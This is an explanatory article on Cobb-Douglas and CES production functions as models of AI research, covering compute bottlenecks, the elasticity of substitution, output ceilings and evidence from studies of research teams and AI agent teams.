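# Cobb-Douglas, CES and o-ring production functions as models of knowledge work and AI research

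## What does a Cobb-Douglas production function assume about research?

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. Economists use production functions for farms, factories and whole countries, and also for research, where the inputs are things like scientists and equipment and the output is new knowledge. The most familiar one is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. It assumes that more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, as long as there is some of each.

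Whether that is true of intellectual work began to matter in practice once AI systems started doing part of AI research. If thinking can substitute for computing power, cheap AI thinking could speed up AI research enormously on existing hardware. Otherwise, the amount of hardware limits how fast research can go. The main alternatives to Cobb-Douglas are the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) family, which includes Cobb-Douglas but also covers inputs that are poor substitutes for each other, and the o-ring model, in which one bad step can spoil a whole project.

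### One lab, two inputs

An AI lab does research using research compute, K, and cognitive labour, L. Research compute is the computing power the lab uses for experiments, as distinct from final training runs and serving users. Cognitive labour is the thinking done by its human researchers or by AI systems. A production function F(K, L) combines the two into research effort, a single number for how much useful research the lab does in, say, a month.

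The marginal product of labour is the extra research effort from adding one researcher while compute stays the same. Returns to scale describe how output changes when both inputs grow together. Returns are constant if doubling both researchers and compute doubles the amount of research. The usual argument for constant returns is replication. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) gives the example of a chip factory, where building a second identical factory with identical workers doubles output. The argument is weaker for research because two identical labs might make the same discovery. Growth economists handle that problem with a separate parameter, discussed below.

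An input's output elasticity is the percentage change in output when that input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. If labour has an output elasticity of 0.6, then 1% more researchers means 0.6% more research effort. An input's cost share is the fraction of the research budget spent on it.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly one. This elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent, so it measures how readily the lab swaps one input for the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and σ is one, the lab ends up with about 10% more compute per researcher. If σ is near zero, the lab barely changes the mix, because it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

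### The formula and what follows from it

In the notation of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Cobb-Douglas function for research effort is

$$F(K,L)=K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

Here γ is the output elasticity of compute and 1−γ that of labour. The exponents add up to one, so returns to scale are constant.

Both inputs are essential because the formula multiplies them. If either is zero, research effort is zero. Even brilliant researchers get nothing done without chips, and a data centre produces no research without a human or an AI to think of experiments.

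However, if compute is fixed at any level above zero, adding labour increases research effort without limit, though each addition contributes less than the one before. The same is true of adding compute when labour is fixed. With γ = 0.4, ten times the labour gives 10^0.6, or about 4, times the research effort, and a thousand times the labour gives about 63 times.

| Cognitive labour (compute fixed) | Research effort | Marginal product of labour |
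| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.0 times | 40% of its starting value |
| 100 times | 16 times | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000 times | about 4,000 times | 0.4% |

The falling numbers in the last column reflect ordinary diminishing returns rather than a bottleneck, since a lab can still reach any level of output by adding enough labour. The formula with these exponents also assumes that a lab that loses 90% of its compute can restore its old output with 4.6 times as many researchers, and that a lab that loses 99.9% can do so with 100 times as many.

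Spending shares also stay constant when prices change. A lab that wants the most research for its money spends until the last dollar on researchers buys as much research effort as the last dollar on compute. The marginal products are (1−γ)F/L for labour and γF/K for compute. Divide each by its price (w for labour, r for compute), set the two equal, and the result is

$$\frac{wL}{rK}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

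The right-hand side contains no prices, so with γ = 0.4 the lab spends 40% of its research budget on compute whatever the price of chips. If the price of compute halves, a lab with a fixed budget buys twice as much compute and spends the same amount on it.

Finally, the percentage rule is the same at every scale. One per cent more labour adds 0.6% to research effort both in a lab of ten people and in a lab running ten million copies of an AI researcher. Forecasts depend on this property more than on any other, and it tends to go unnoticed because of how forecasters choose the exponents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a lab minimises its costs and returns are constant, each input's cost share equals its output elasticity, so a forecaster can take the exponents from a budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*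 (2025) uses this method for research in general. Labour makes up around 70% of R&D spending in data from the US National Science Foundation, so the paper sets the exponent on cognitive labour to 0.7, with the caveat that cognitive labour and human labour are not the same thing.

The equality between shares and elasticities holds for many functions besides Cobb-Douglas, but only at the lab's current mix of inputs. Cobb-Douglas also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every other mix, which budget data from one year can't establish. For AI labs, even the one-year figures are mostly missing, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend running AI systems as researchers. They also think the form of the true function is not obvious, and would rather measure the elasticity directly than guess the formula.

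### Why it became the default

Paul Douglas, an economist who later became a US senator, presented the function in 1927 in a paper with Charles Cobb. The formula itself was older. Biddle, in *Progress through Regression*, traces it to Knut Wicksell and others, and locates the novelty of the 1927 paper in the method of estimation. Take logarithms of both sides and the function becomes a straight line:

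$$\ln F=\gamma\ln K+(1-\gamma)\ln L$$

A linear regression on logged data then gives the exponents. Cobb and Douglas ran one on US manufacturing from 1899 to 1922, with physical capital in place of compute. *"A Theory of Production" The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function* (Felipe and Adams, 2005) reports that they found exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, very close to the shares of income that workers and owners of capital received. The formula predicts steady income shares, so the match seemed to confirm it.

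Growth theorists also liked Cobb-Douglas because it let them model steady growth without having to defend the assumption that all technical progress works by making labour more productive. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2004) sets out the standard theorem that a conventional growth model can produce steady growth, with capital keeping a positive share of income, only if the production function is Cobb-Douglas or all technical progress takes that form.

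The Cobb-Douglas function also has few parameters, which is a large advantage when data are scarce. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025; Michael Douglas, not Paul) wanted to explain why AI papers and patents double about every ten years when computing power doubles about every two. They had only a few decades of annual observations, so they chose a minimal model. They took an exponent of 0.20 for computing capital from payroll data on research organisations, which left one free parameter to fit. An exponent of 0.20 turns a two-year doubling into a ten-year one, and the model fits the long-run record reasonably well, although benchmark scores have risen faster than papers.

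These reasons are mostly about convenience, and the good fit of 1928 is weaker evidence than it seems. Felipe and Adams argue that the fit is close to automatic. Value added equals wages plus profits by definition. If the two shares hold steady and wage and profit rates grow at constant rates, that definition can be rearranged into the Cobb-Douglas formula, whatever happens inside the factories. When they reran the original data with a time trend to allow for technical progress, the exponent on capital came out at −0.53, which makes no economic sense. The shares are also not all that steady. In separate work, Jones documents both trends and variation in capital shares.

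### From research effort to new ideas

Research effort is not yet progress. To get from one to the other, growth economists use an idea production function, a formula for the rate of technological progress given research effort and what is already known. In the version that Whitfill and Wu apply to AI labs, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$$

A is the level of technology, which for an AI lab means the quality of its algorithms. One can measure it by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The constant θ sets the units.

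The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. In Jones's account, researchers build on earlier discoveries, which pushes φ above zero, but the easiest discoveries may already have been made, which pushes it below zero. For forecasts, the threshold at one matters more than the threshold at zero, because people usually care about percentage improvements. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a technology growth rate of θA^(φ−1)F^λ, so whenever φ is below one, a constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. For example, if φ = 0.5 and A quadruples, the same team adds twice as much to A each year as before, but the growth rate halves.

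The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, the problem with the replication argument above. Two teams may pursue the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result. With λ = 0.7, doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by 62% rather than 100%.

Estimates of both exponents are rough because there is no good unit for ideas, so researchers use patents or productivity statistics instead. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites two meta-analyses. One found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, and the other found a fairly strong "stepping on toes" loss as research inputs grow.

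Putting the Cobb-Douglas function inside the idea production function gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}K^{\gamma\lambda}L^{(1-\gamma)\lambda}$$

With γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7, ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 4, but it multiplies the rate of progress at a given level of technology by only 2.6. A thousand times the labour multiplies that rate by 18. Duplication reduces the gains from adding labour, but they still have no upper limit.

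### Cobb-Douglas in studies of AI research

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated a function of this kind. They collected 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on two standard tasks, image classification and object detection. They estimated the computing power behind each model from its paper. To measure the research talent behind it, they used a neural network trained on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from their authors' track records. They measured output as the model's improvement over the baselines that researchers used for comparison at the time.

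Pooling the two tasks, they found that 1% more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more research talent with 0.28 to 0.30%. In the notation used here, this gives a λ of 0.42 to 0.47 and a γ of slightly over a third. Across all their specifications, a cost-minimising lab would spend 29 to 44% of its research budget on compute, whereas capital equipment accounts for 3 to 20% in most US science and engineering.

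Besiroglu and colleagues raised the assumption that σ equals one as a concern, because compute grows faster than the number of scientists and the ratio of compute to scientists keeps rising. If scientists were harder to replace with compute than Cobb-Douglas allows, the correct share for compute would be lower than they reported. They therefore re-estimated the model with σ free to vary, and the estimates of σ clustered tightly around one.

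This evidence supports the formula over the range of teams and compute budgets in those papers, but is weaker outside that range. The papers' method approximates the general CES formula around σ = 1, so it is most reliable if the true σ is close to one. The data also come from human teams, not from labs where AI labour has grown much more than the hardware.

Forecasters have also used the formula with much less data. A 2025 discussion on an online forum started from a guess that AI researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. The base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.4, so compute got the exponent 0.4 and labour the remaining 0.6. Under Cobb-Douglas, the growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by their exponents. If compute grows fourfold a year and labour 1.6-fold, effort grows about 2.3-fold.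 The participants wanted to know whether a software intelligence explosion was feasible, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software while hardware stays fixed. The ratio of labour to compute might change by a factor of many thousands in that scenario, but the exponent came from a guess about a tenfold change.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) departs from Cobb-Douglas, which fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at one. It sets σ between zero and one for the tasks that make up AI research, which makes the tasks complements.

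Critics of Cobb-Douglas object that a lab with a fixed stock of chips may not get 63 times as much research from a thousand times as much cognitive labour, because the number of experiments it can run would eventually limit progress. If they are right, the formula could fit past data well and still be badly wrong in the case forecasters care about most, where AI labour multiplies while hardware stays fixed.

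## How is Cobb-Douglas a special case of CES?

Stating the critics' objection precisely requires a formula in which an input can be harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas allows. Economists mostly use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. As in Cobb-Douglas, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same at every mix of inputs, but in CES it can take any value from zero upwards. When σ is one, CES is Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below one, there is a limit to what a lab with a fixed number of chips can do, however much thinking it adds.

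### The formula

With K for research compute and L for cognitive labour, the CES function is

$$F(K,L)=\left[\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The weight γ lies between zero and one. The substitution parameter ρ can be any number up to one, and a negative ρ means the inputs are complements. A ρ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5, −0.4 to about 0.71, −0.2 to 0.83 and +0.5 to 2. Many older papers write −ρ for ρ, so their signs are reversed. Returns to scale are constant because doubling both inputs multiplies the bracket by 2^ρ, which the outer exponent turns back into 2.

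The link between σ and ρ comes from the way a lab chooses its inputs. Dividing the marginal product of labour by that of compute gives

$$\frac{\partial F/\partial L}{\partial F/\partial K}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

A lab that minimises its costs sets this ratio equal to the relative price of the inputs, w/r. Solving for the mix of inputs and taking logarithms gives

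$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\frac{1}{1-\rho}\ln\frac{w}{r}+\frac{1}{1-\rho}\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The coefficient on ln(w/r) is σ by definition, so σ = 1/(1−ρ). Whitfill and Wu use this equation to estimate σ for AI labs.

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow made the CES function famous in a 1961 paper on capital and labour. They started from data showing that, within one industry, value added per worker was higher in countries with higher wages, but rose less than in proportion. In *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office, Miller (2008) describes how they assumed a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of value added per worker and the logarithm of the wage, then derived the production function that would produce it. The slope of the line is σ, which equals one under Cobb-Douglas.

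Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, lists uses of the CES function from 1954 and 1956 and accepts that another pair of economists derived it independently. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, treats the function as an example of several people making the same discovery at about the same time.

### Three limits

Putting ρ = 0 straight into the formula fails, because the outer exponent 1/ρ is then undefined. Instead, take logarithms and look at what happens as ρ approaches zero:

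$$\ln F=\frac{\ln\left[\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]}{\rho}$$

K^ρ and L^ρ both approach one, so the bracket approaches γ + (1−γ) = 1 and its logarithm approaches zero. The denominator approaches zero as well. L'Hôpital's rule deals with this situation: the fraction has the same limit as the derivative of the top divided by the derivative of the bottom. With respect to ρ, the derivative of the bottom is 1. The derivative of K^ρ is K^ρ ln K, so the derivative of the top is

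$$\frac{\gamma K^{\rho}\ln K+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\ln L}{\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}}\;\longrightarrow\;\gamma\ln K+(1-\gamma)\ln L$$

Undoing the logarithm gives F = K^γ L^(1−γ), which is Cobb-Douglas with the same γ. The proof works only if the two weights add up to one, because otherwise the numerator would not go to zero and the limit would not exist.

For the opposite extreme, let ρ go to minus infinity, and suppose that compute is the scarcer input, so K is less than L. Taking K outside the bracket gives

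$$F=K\left[\gamma+(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

L/K is greater than one, so raising it to a large negative power gives something close to zero, and the bracket approaches γ. The outer exponent 1/ρ also approaches zero, and γ to the power zero is one, which leaves F = K. If labour is scarcer, the same steps give F = L, so F is the smaller of K and L. This is the Leontief function, with σ = 0. If each researcher needs one chip, a lab with ten chips and a thousand researchers gets no more done than a lab with ten of each.

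At ρ = 1 the exponents disappear and F = γK + (1−γ)L, a weighted sum with infinite σ. One more researcher adds the same amount whether the lab has a million chips or none. A lab with no compute can still do research at any positive ρ. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, it does a quarter as much as a lab with the same number of researchers and an equal amount of compute.

Cobb-Douglas is therefore the borderline case. Output is zero without compute, as it is for every negative ρ, but any positive amount of compute allows unlimited output, which is also true for every positive ρ.

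### The ceiling on output

Measure both inputs in multiples of their present amounts, so that K = L = 1 today and research effort is also 1. Now keep K at 1 and let labour grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the labour term drops out of the bracket, and research effort approaches

$$F_{\max}=\gamma^{1/\rho}$$

Output gets arbitrarily close to this ceiling but never reaches it. Because returns to scale are constant, doubling the number of chips doubles the ceiling.

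The case ρ = −1 is the easiest to picture. Suppose that a project takes half its time waiting for experiments and half thinking about them. Infinitely fast thinking removes the second half, so the project finishes in half the time, and the ceiling is 2. With less negative values of ρ the ceiling is higher, but how much higher depends on γ:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, γ = 0.3 | Ceiling, γ = 0.5 | Ceiling, γ = 0.7 |
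| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 412 | 32 | 5.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 170,000 | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none | none |

Most of the ceilings quoted in the debate about AI come from the γ = 0.5 column. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES formula to the pace of software progress. It sets the weight γ to 0.5 throughout, treating it as less important than ρ. It takes a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15 from studies of other parts of the economy, which implies a maximum speed of between 2 and 100 times today's. The note argues that the lower ceilings are implausible for AI research.

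That seems like a mistake, since changing γ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to 412 when ρ = −0.2. When both inputs equal 1, γ is also compute's share of a cost-minimising lab's research budget, which is 29 to 44% for computer vision according to Besiroglu and colleagues' figures. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 22 if that share is 29% and about 8 if it is 44%.

The ceiling is just as sensitive to σ when σ is close to one. Forethought uses an estimate of σ = 0.7 for US manufacturing and rounds the corresponding ρ to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5.0. That difference hardly matters, but raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and few empirical studies could distinguish those two values of σ.

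The limit on the speed of progress also differs from the limit on research effort. With a duplication exponent λ of 0.7, a 32-fold limit on effort becomes an 11-fold limit on the rate of progress at a given level of technology.

Finally, a lab can stay far below its ceiling for a long time. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, getting halfway to the ceiling of 5.7 takes about 17 times as much labour. With ρ = −0.2, getting halfway to 32 takes about 14,000 times as much, and with ρ = −0.1, getting halfway to 1,024 takes about 280 billion times as much. When ρ is this close to zero, the limit may never matter in practice, though diminishing returns are still steeper than under Cobb-Douglas.

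### Why ordinary data barely tell the forms apart

The next table compares research effort under four values of ρ, again with γ = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| Cognitive labour | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 31.6 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
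| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

Cobb-Douglas and the function with ρ = −0.4 differ by about 2% when labour doubles, but by a factor of more than six when it grows a thousandfold. Forethought says that the gap between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 is not big while cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is fair at 10 times, but at 1,000 times the two functions differ by a factor of three.

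To see why the curves start so close together, write x for ln(L/K) and rearrange the CES function:

$$\ln F=\ln K+\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\left[\gamma+(1-\gamma)e^{\rho x}\right]$$

When ρx is small, e^(ρx) is roughly 1 + ρx + ½ρ²x², and ln(1+u) is roughly u − ½u². Substitute both and drop everything beyond the square of x, and the result is

$$\ln F\approx\gamma\ln K+(1-\gamma)\ln L+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\left(\ln L-\ln K\right)^2$$

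*On Estimation of the CES Production Function* (Kmenta, 1967) introduced this expansion. The first two terms are Cobb-Douglas, and the last is a correction proportional to the square of the log ratio of the inputs. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the correction is −0.05 times that square. If the inputs start equal, doubling labour makes the square 0.48, and the correction lowers output by 2.4% relative to Cobb-Douglas. A tenfold increase in labour makes the square 5.3, and the correction lowers output by 23%.

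An economist who fits Cobb-Douglas to data would see even less of a difference, because adjusting the exponent can make up for most of it. Suppose the true function has ρ = −0.4 and labour varies by a factor of two. A Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.465 on labour, instead of 0.5, then fits to within 0.6% over the whole range, and nobody measures research output that accurately. But at a thousand times the labour, the fitted function predicts that output rises 25-fold, when it actually rises 4.9-fold. According to Forethought, many estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold.

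The expansion itself is no good for extrapolation either. Kmenta checked it against the exact function and found that, for a σ of two-thirds, the error stayed below 3% even when one input was ten times as plentiful as the other. Beyond that range it becomes badly inaccurate. In the ρ = −0.4 example, the approximation has output peaking when labour reaches about 148 times its original level and then falling, whereas output in the exact CES function keeps rising with labour.

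It allows a simple test of Cobb-Douglas, which involves adding the squared term to an ordinary Cobb-Douglas regression and checking whether its coefficient differs from zero. Kmenta ran this test on US non-farm data for 1947 to 1960 and got a σ of 0.67, which was not significantly different from one. With constant returns and equal weights, a σ of 0.67 would mean a ceiling of about four, while a σ of one means no ceiling. Two standard errors either side of Kmenta's estimate span about 0.4 to 1.6, so the estimate is too imprecise to count against Cobb-Douglas or to give it much support.

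The distinction mattered little for economic growth after the war. Nerlove reports a calculation by the economist Richard Nelson for the same period, in which US capital grew about 3% a year faster than the labour force. Assuming a σ of 0.5 instead of one changes predicted growth by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove replies that σ may matter much more over long periods or when one input grows far faster than the other. A lab that increased its AI labour tenfold in a year on the same chips would be an extreme example. Its two inputs would differ in yearly growth by 2.3 in logarithms, against 0.03 in Nelson's case, and the square of the gap would be nearly 6,000 times as large.

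Miller describes simulations in which Cobb-Douglas fitted almost perfectly even in economies that broke its assumptions, which supports Felipe and Adams's point about automatic fit. The economist Anwar Shaikh also got an excellent fit from a data set he made whose points spelled out the word HUMBUG. When researchers estimated CES directly in simulations where they knew the true σ, their estimates of σ varied wildly because the size of the errors barely changed near the true value.

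Estimates from real data have been similarly unstable. Arrow and colleagues compared industries across nineteen countries and got estimates of σ from 0.72 for dairy products to about one for non-ferrous metals. When Victor Fuchs reran their regressions allowing for differences between developed and less developed countries, most of the estimates rose, many to above one. Nerlove concluded that slight changes in the period or the concepts could produce drastically different values.

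Even a reliable estimate of the squared term would not establish that CES is the right alternative. *Second-Order Approximations for Estimating Production Functions* (Corbo, 1976) shows that a function whose elasticity of substitution changes with the input mix has an expansion of the same form. In most of the numerical cases Corbo tried, the expansion approximated that function better than it approximated CES. So a study could show convincingly that σ is below one at today's input mix without showing that it stays below one when labour grows a thousandfold, as the ceiling requires.

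### What happens to spending when one input gets cheaper

Spending shares offer a better test than output. Combining the lab's choice of inputs with their prices gives the ratio of compute spending to labour spending:

$$\frac{rK}{wL}=\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

If compute gets cheaper relative to labour, r/w falls. With σ below one, the exponent 1−σ is positive, so compute's share of spending falls too. With σ equal to one, the exponent is zero and the share stays constant. With σ above one, the share rises, because the lab buys so much more compute that it spends more on it in total. For example, take a lab that spends 40% of its research budget on compute, and let the price of compute fall by 90% relative to wages:

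| σ | Compute per researcher | Compute's share of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 17% |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 26% |
| 1 | 10 times | 40% |
| 2 | 100 times | 87% |

de La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, give the textbook version in terms of quantities. With two inputs, constant returns and cost minimisation, the faster-growing input gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one.

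Spending shares are more informative than output because they change sooner. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, doubling labour lowers output by only 2.4% relative to Cobb-Douglas, but labour's share of spending falls from 50% to 43%. The share is 28% after a tenfold increase in labour and 6% after a thousandfold increase. Labour's share is also its output elasticity, so after the thousandfold increase, 1% more labour adds only 0.06% to research effort. A lab that kept good accounts could therefore notice a bottleneck developing long before it reached the ceiling.

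Applying the test is harder, because technology changes along with prices. If better software lets each chip run twice as many useful experiments, the compute cost of each experiment halves, even if the chip's rental price stays the same. Miller points out that researchers cannot use changes in shares and input ratios to separate the effect of σ from the effect of technical progress that favours one input, unless they make an assumption about that progress. For example, in work on the US economy that Miller cites, Pol Antràs found that assuming progress favours neither input pushes estimates of σ towards one. When Antràs instead let the productivity of capital and of labour grow at separate constant rates, the estimates were significantly below one.

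For AI labs, whether a falling wage share implies substitutes or complements also depends on which input is counted. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of compute falls steeply relative to wages. If compute is the input, a falling wage share means that compute and labour are substitutes. But the largest models have grown so fast that the price of an experiment near their scale has risen faster than wages. If those experiments are the input, the same fall in the wage share means that they and labour are complements.

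## Why might Cobb-Douglas misdescribe knowledge work?

We cannot yet determine σ from the data, so critics of Cobb-Douglas mostly argue from how people do research. They claim that research needs more than a large number of researchers, such as good judgement, time, coordination or experimental results, and that this other input stays scarce while AI labour multiplies. Both claims are compatible with Cobb-Douglas, in which adding labour to a fixed stock of compute already brings diminishing returns. To reject it, critics need the further premise that, beyond some point, extra researchers cannot make up for the shortage, even if the lab reorganises its work around them. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, which is more plausible for some shortages than for others.

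### Three kinds of substitution

People who call research inputs hard to substitute may mean that one worker is a poor replacement for another, that one task is a poor replacement for another (as when a project has plenty of code and nobody to decide what to test), or that labour is a poor replacement for compute. A Cobb-Douglas function of compute (K) and labour (L) specifies only how those two substitute for each other. It doesn't specify how to combine workers and tasks into L, and forecasters often just count researchers without comment.

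A lab can therefore hit a ceiling even if Cobb-Douglas describes the trade-off between labour and compute exactly. Suppose that cognitive labour combines coding, C, with judgement about what to test, J, and that these are complements:

$$F=K^{0.4}L^{0.6},\qquad L=\left[\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}J^{-1}\right]^{-1}$$

If all the inputs start at 1 and AI makes coding unlimited while judgement and compute stay the same, L at most doubles, so research effort rises by a factor of at most 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Conversely, a lab whose workers and tasks are all interchangeable may get nothing from extra labour because it has run out of chips.

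Estimates of the elasticity of substitution that seem to conflict could both be right, because they may concern different kinds of substitution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software development. AI tools produced large gains on individual tasks, but human bottlenecks later in the process offset much of the benefit. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for computer vision clustered around one, but they were for substitution between research talent and compute.

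*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61 between research tasks. In its model, compute means the hardware that runs AI researchers, and experiments are not included, so this σ has no bearing on whether a shortage of experimental compute would hold research back.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The usual way to add up labour is to give each researcher a number of efficiency units, q, and take the sum:

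$$L=\sum_i q_i$$

If a first-year student counts as one unit of labor and an outstanding researcher as a thousand, Cobb-Douglas implies that a thousand students can replace the researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It is implausible that any number of first-year computer science students, or any number of copies of a mediocre AI model, would do better AI research than Radford.

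This is a good objection to calculating L as a sum, but not to using Cobb-Douglas to combine labour and compute. A forecaster can keep the formula and change how L is calculated, for example by dividing research into tasks and letting weak researchers contribute nothing to the hardest ones.

Measured differences between workers are also smaller than the Radford example suggests. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* reports a review by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, who combined 68 studies of work output with 17 studies of work samples. The standard deviation of individual output was 19% of the average in simple jobs and 48% in complex professional and managerial ones. If output follows a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average in a complex job produces about twice as much as an average colleague, so two average colleagues could replace them. But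 these studies must measure output on a common scale, which can't capture a discovery that weaker workers would never make.

AI researchers seem to think researcher quality matters a lot. Forethought cites a survey in which eight of them guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times. With γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7, getting the same speed-up from numbers alone would take about 71 times as many researchers. With σ = 0.71 and equal weights, no number of researchers would be enough, because research effort could not exceed 5.7 times today's level.

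Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a model that only counts researchers will overestimate the value of extra copies of today's AI systems and underestimate the value of better systems.

### Steps that have to happen in order

If L measures the total amount of thinking in a month, a thousand people count the same as one person who thinks a thousand times as fast. But suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes one person a 40-hour week and needs the result of the step before. A thousand people would still take ten weeks to finish it, while the fast thinker would take 24 minutes.

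AI researchers who think quickly could therefore reduce a delay that hiring cannot, as long as the steps consist of thinking. Experiments are harder to speed up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

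However, the order of the steps is partly a choice. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on cloud hardware, gave an AI agent 16 graphics processors and had it improve a script that trains a small neural network. The agent ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, so it could test six model widths in one round instead of six. It took about 8 hours to match a result that a simulated one-at-a-time search reached in about 72, so 16 times the hardware made the search about 9 times as fast. SkyPilot ran this test itself and compared the agent with a simulated baseline. The test also used a single agent, so it is evidence about running experiments in parallel, not about adding researchers.

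A fixed sequence of steps does not rule out a smooth production function either. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination. The model is compatible with a CES form. In it, the best way to bundle work into jobs changes once AI can carry out several consecutive steps.

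### Dividing the work

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

Cobb-Douglas cannot describe a team whose total output falls as it grows, because in that formula more labour always raises output. Suppose each person spends 1% of their time dealing with each colleague. A team of 10 then does the work of 9.1 undistracted people, a team of 50 does the work of 25.5, and a team of 100 does the work of one. Beyond about 50 members, each newcomer lowers output. CES cannot describe this either, because even in the Leontief case surplus workers leave output unchanged.

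Managers can reduce communication overhead by limiting who talks to whom. Brooks suggested organising programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one lead. In a team of 100, if everyone else talks only to a coordinator, there are 99 links instead of 4,950. If managers had no better plan, they could still send surplus workers home, so output would level off rather than fall.

AI agents make it easy to vary team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per agent were lowest at around eight agents. They treat this as the efficient team size, but that seems generous, since total token use kept rising with team size while the application stayed the same. Tokens per agent also don't measure software quality. When Wu and colleagues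 organised the agents as a surgical team, quality and token use were comparable to those of other frameworks, but the work took longer.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task where each step constrains the next, every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Errors also spread further without a coordinator, which is similar to the o-ring idea that one bad step can spoil the whole. But the study kept the total computing budget constant, so adding agents left less for each. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of dividing a fixed amount of labour, and only weak evidence about the return to adding more.

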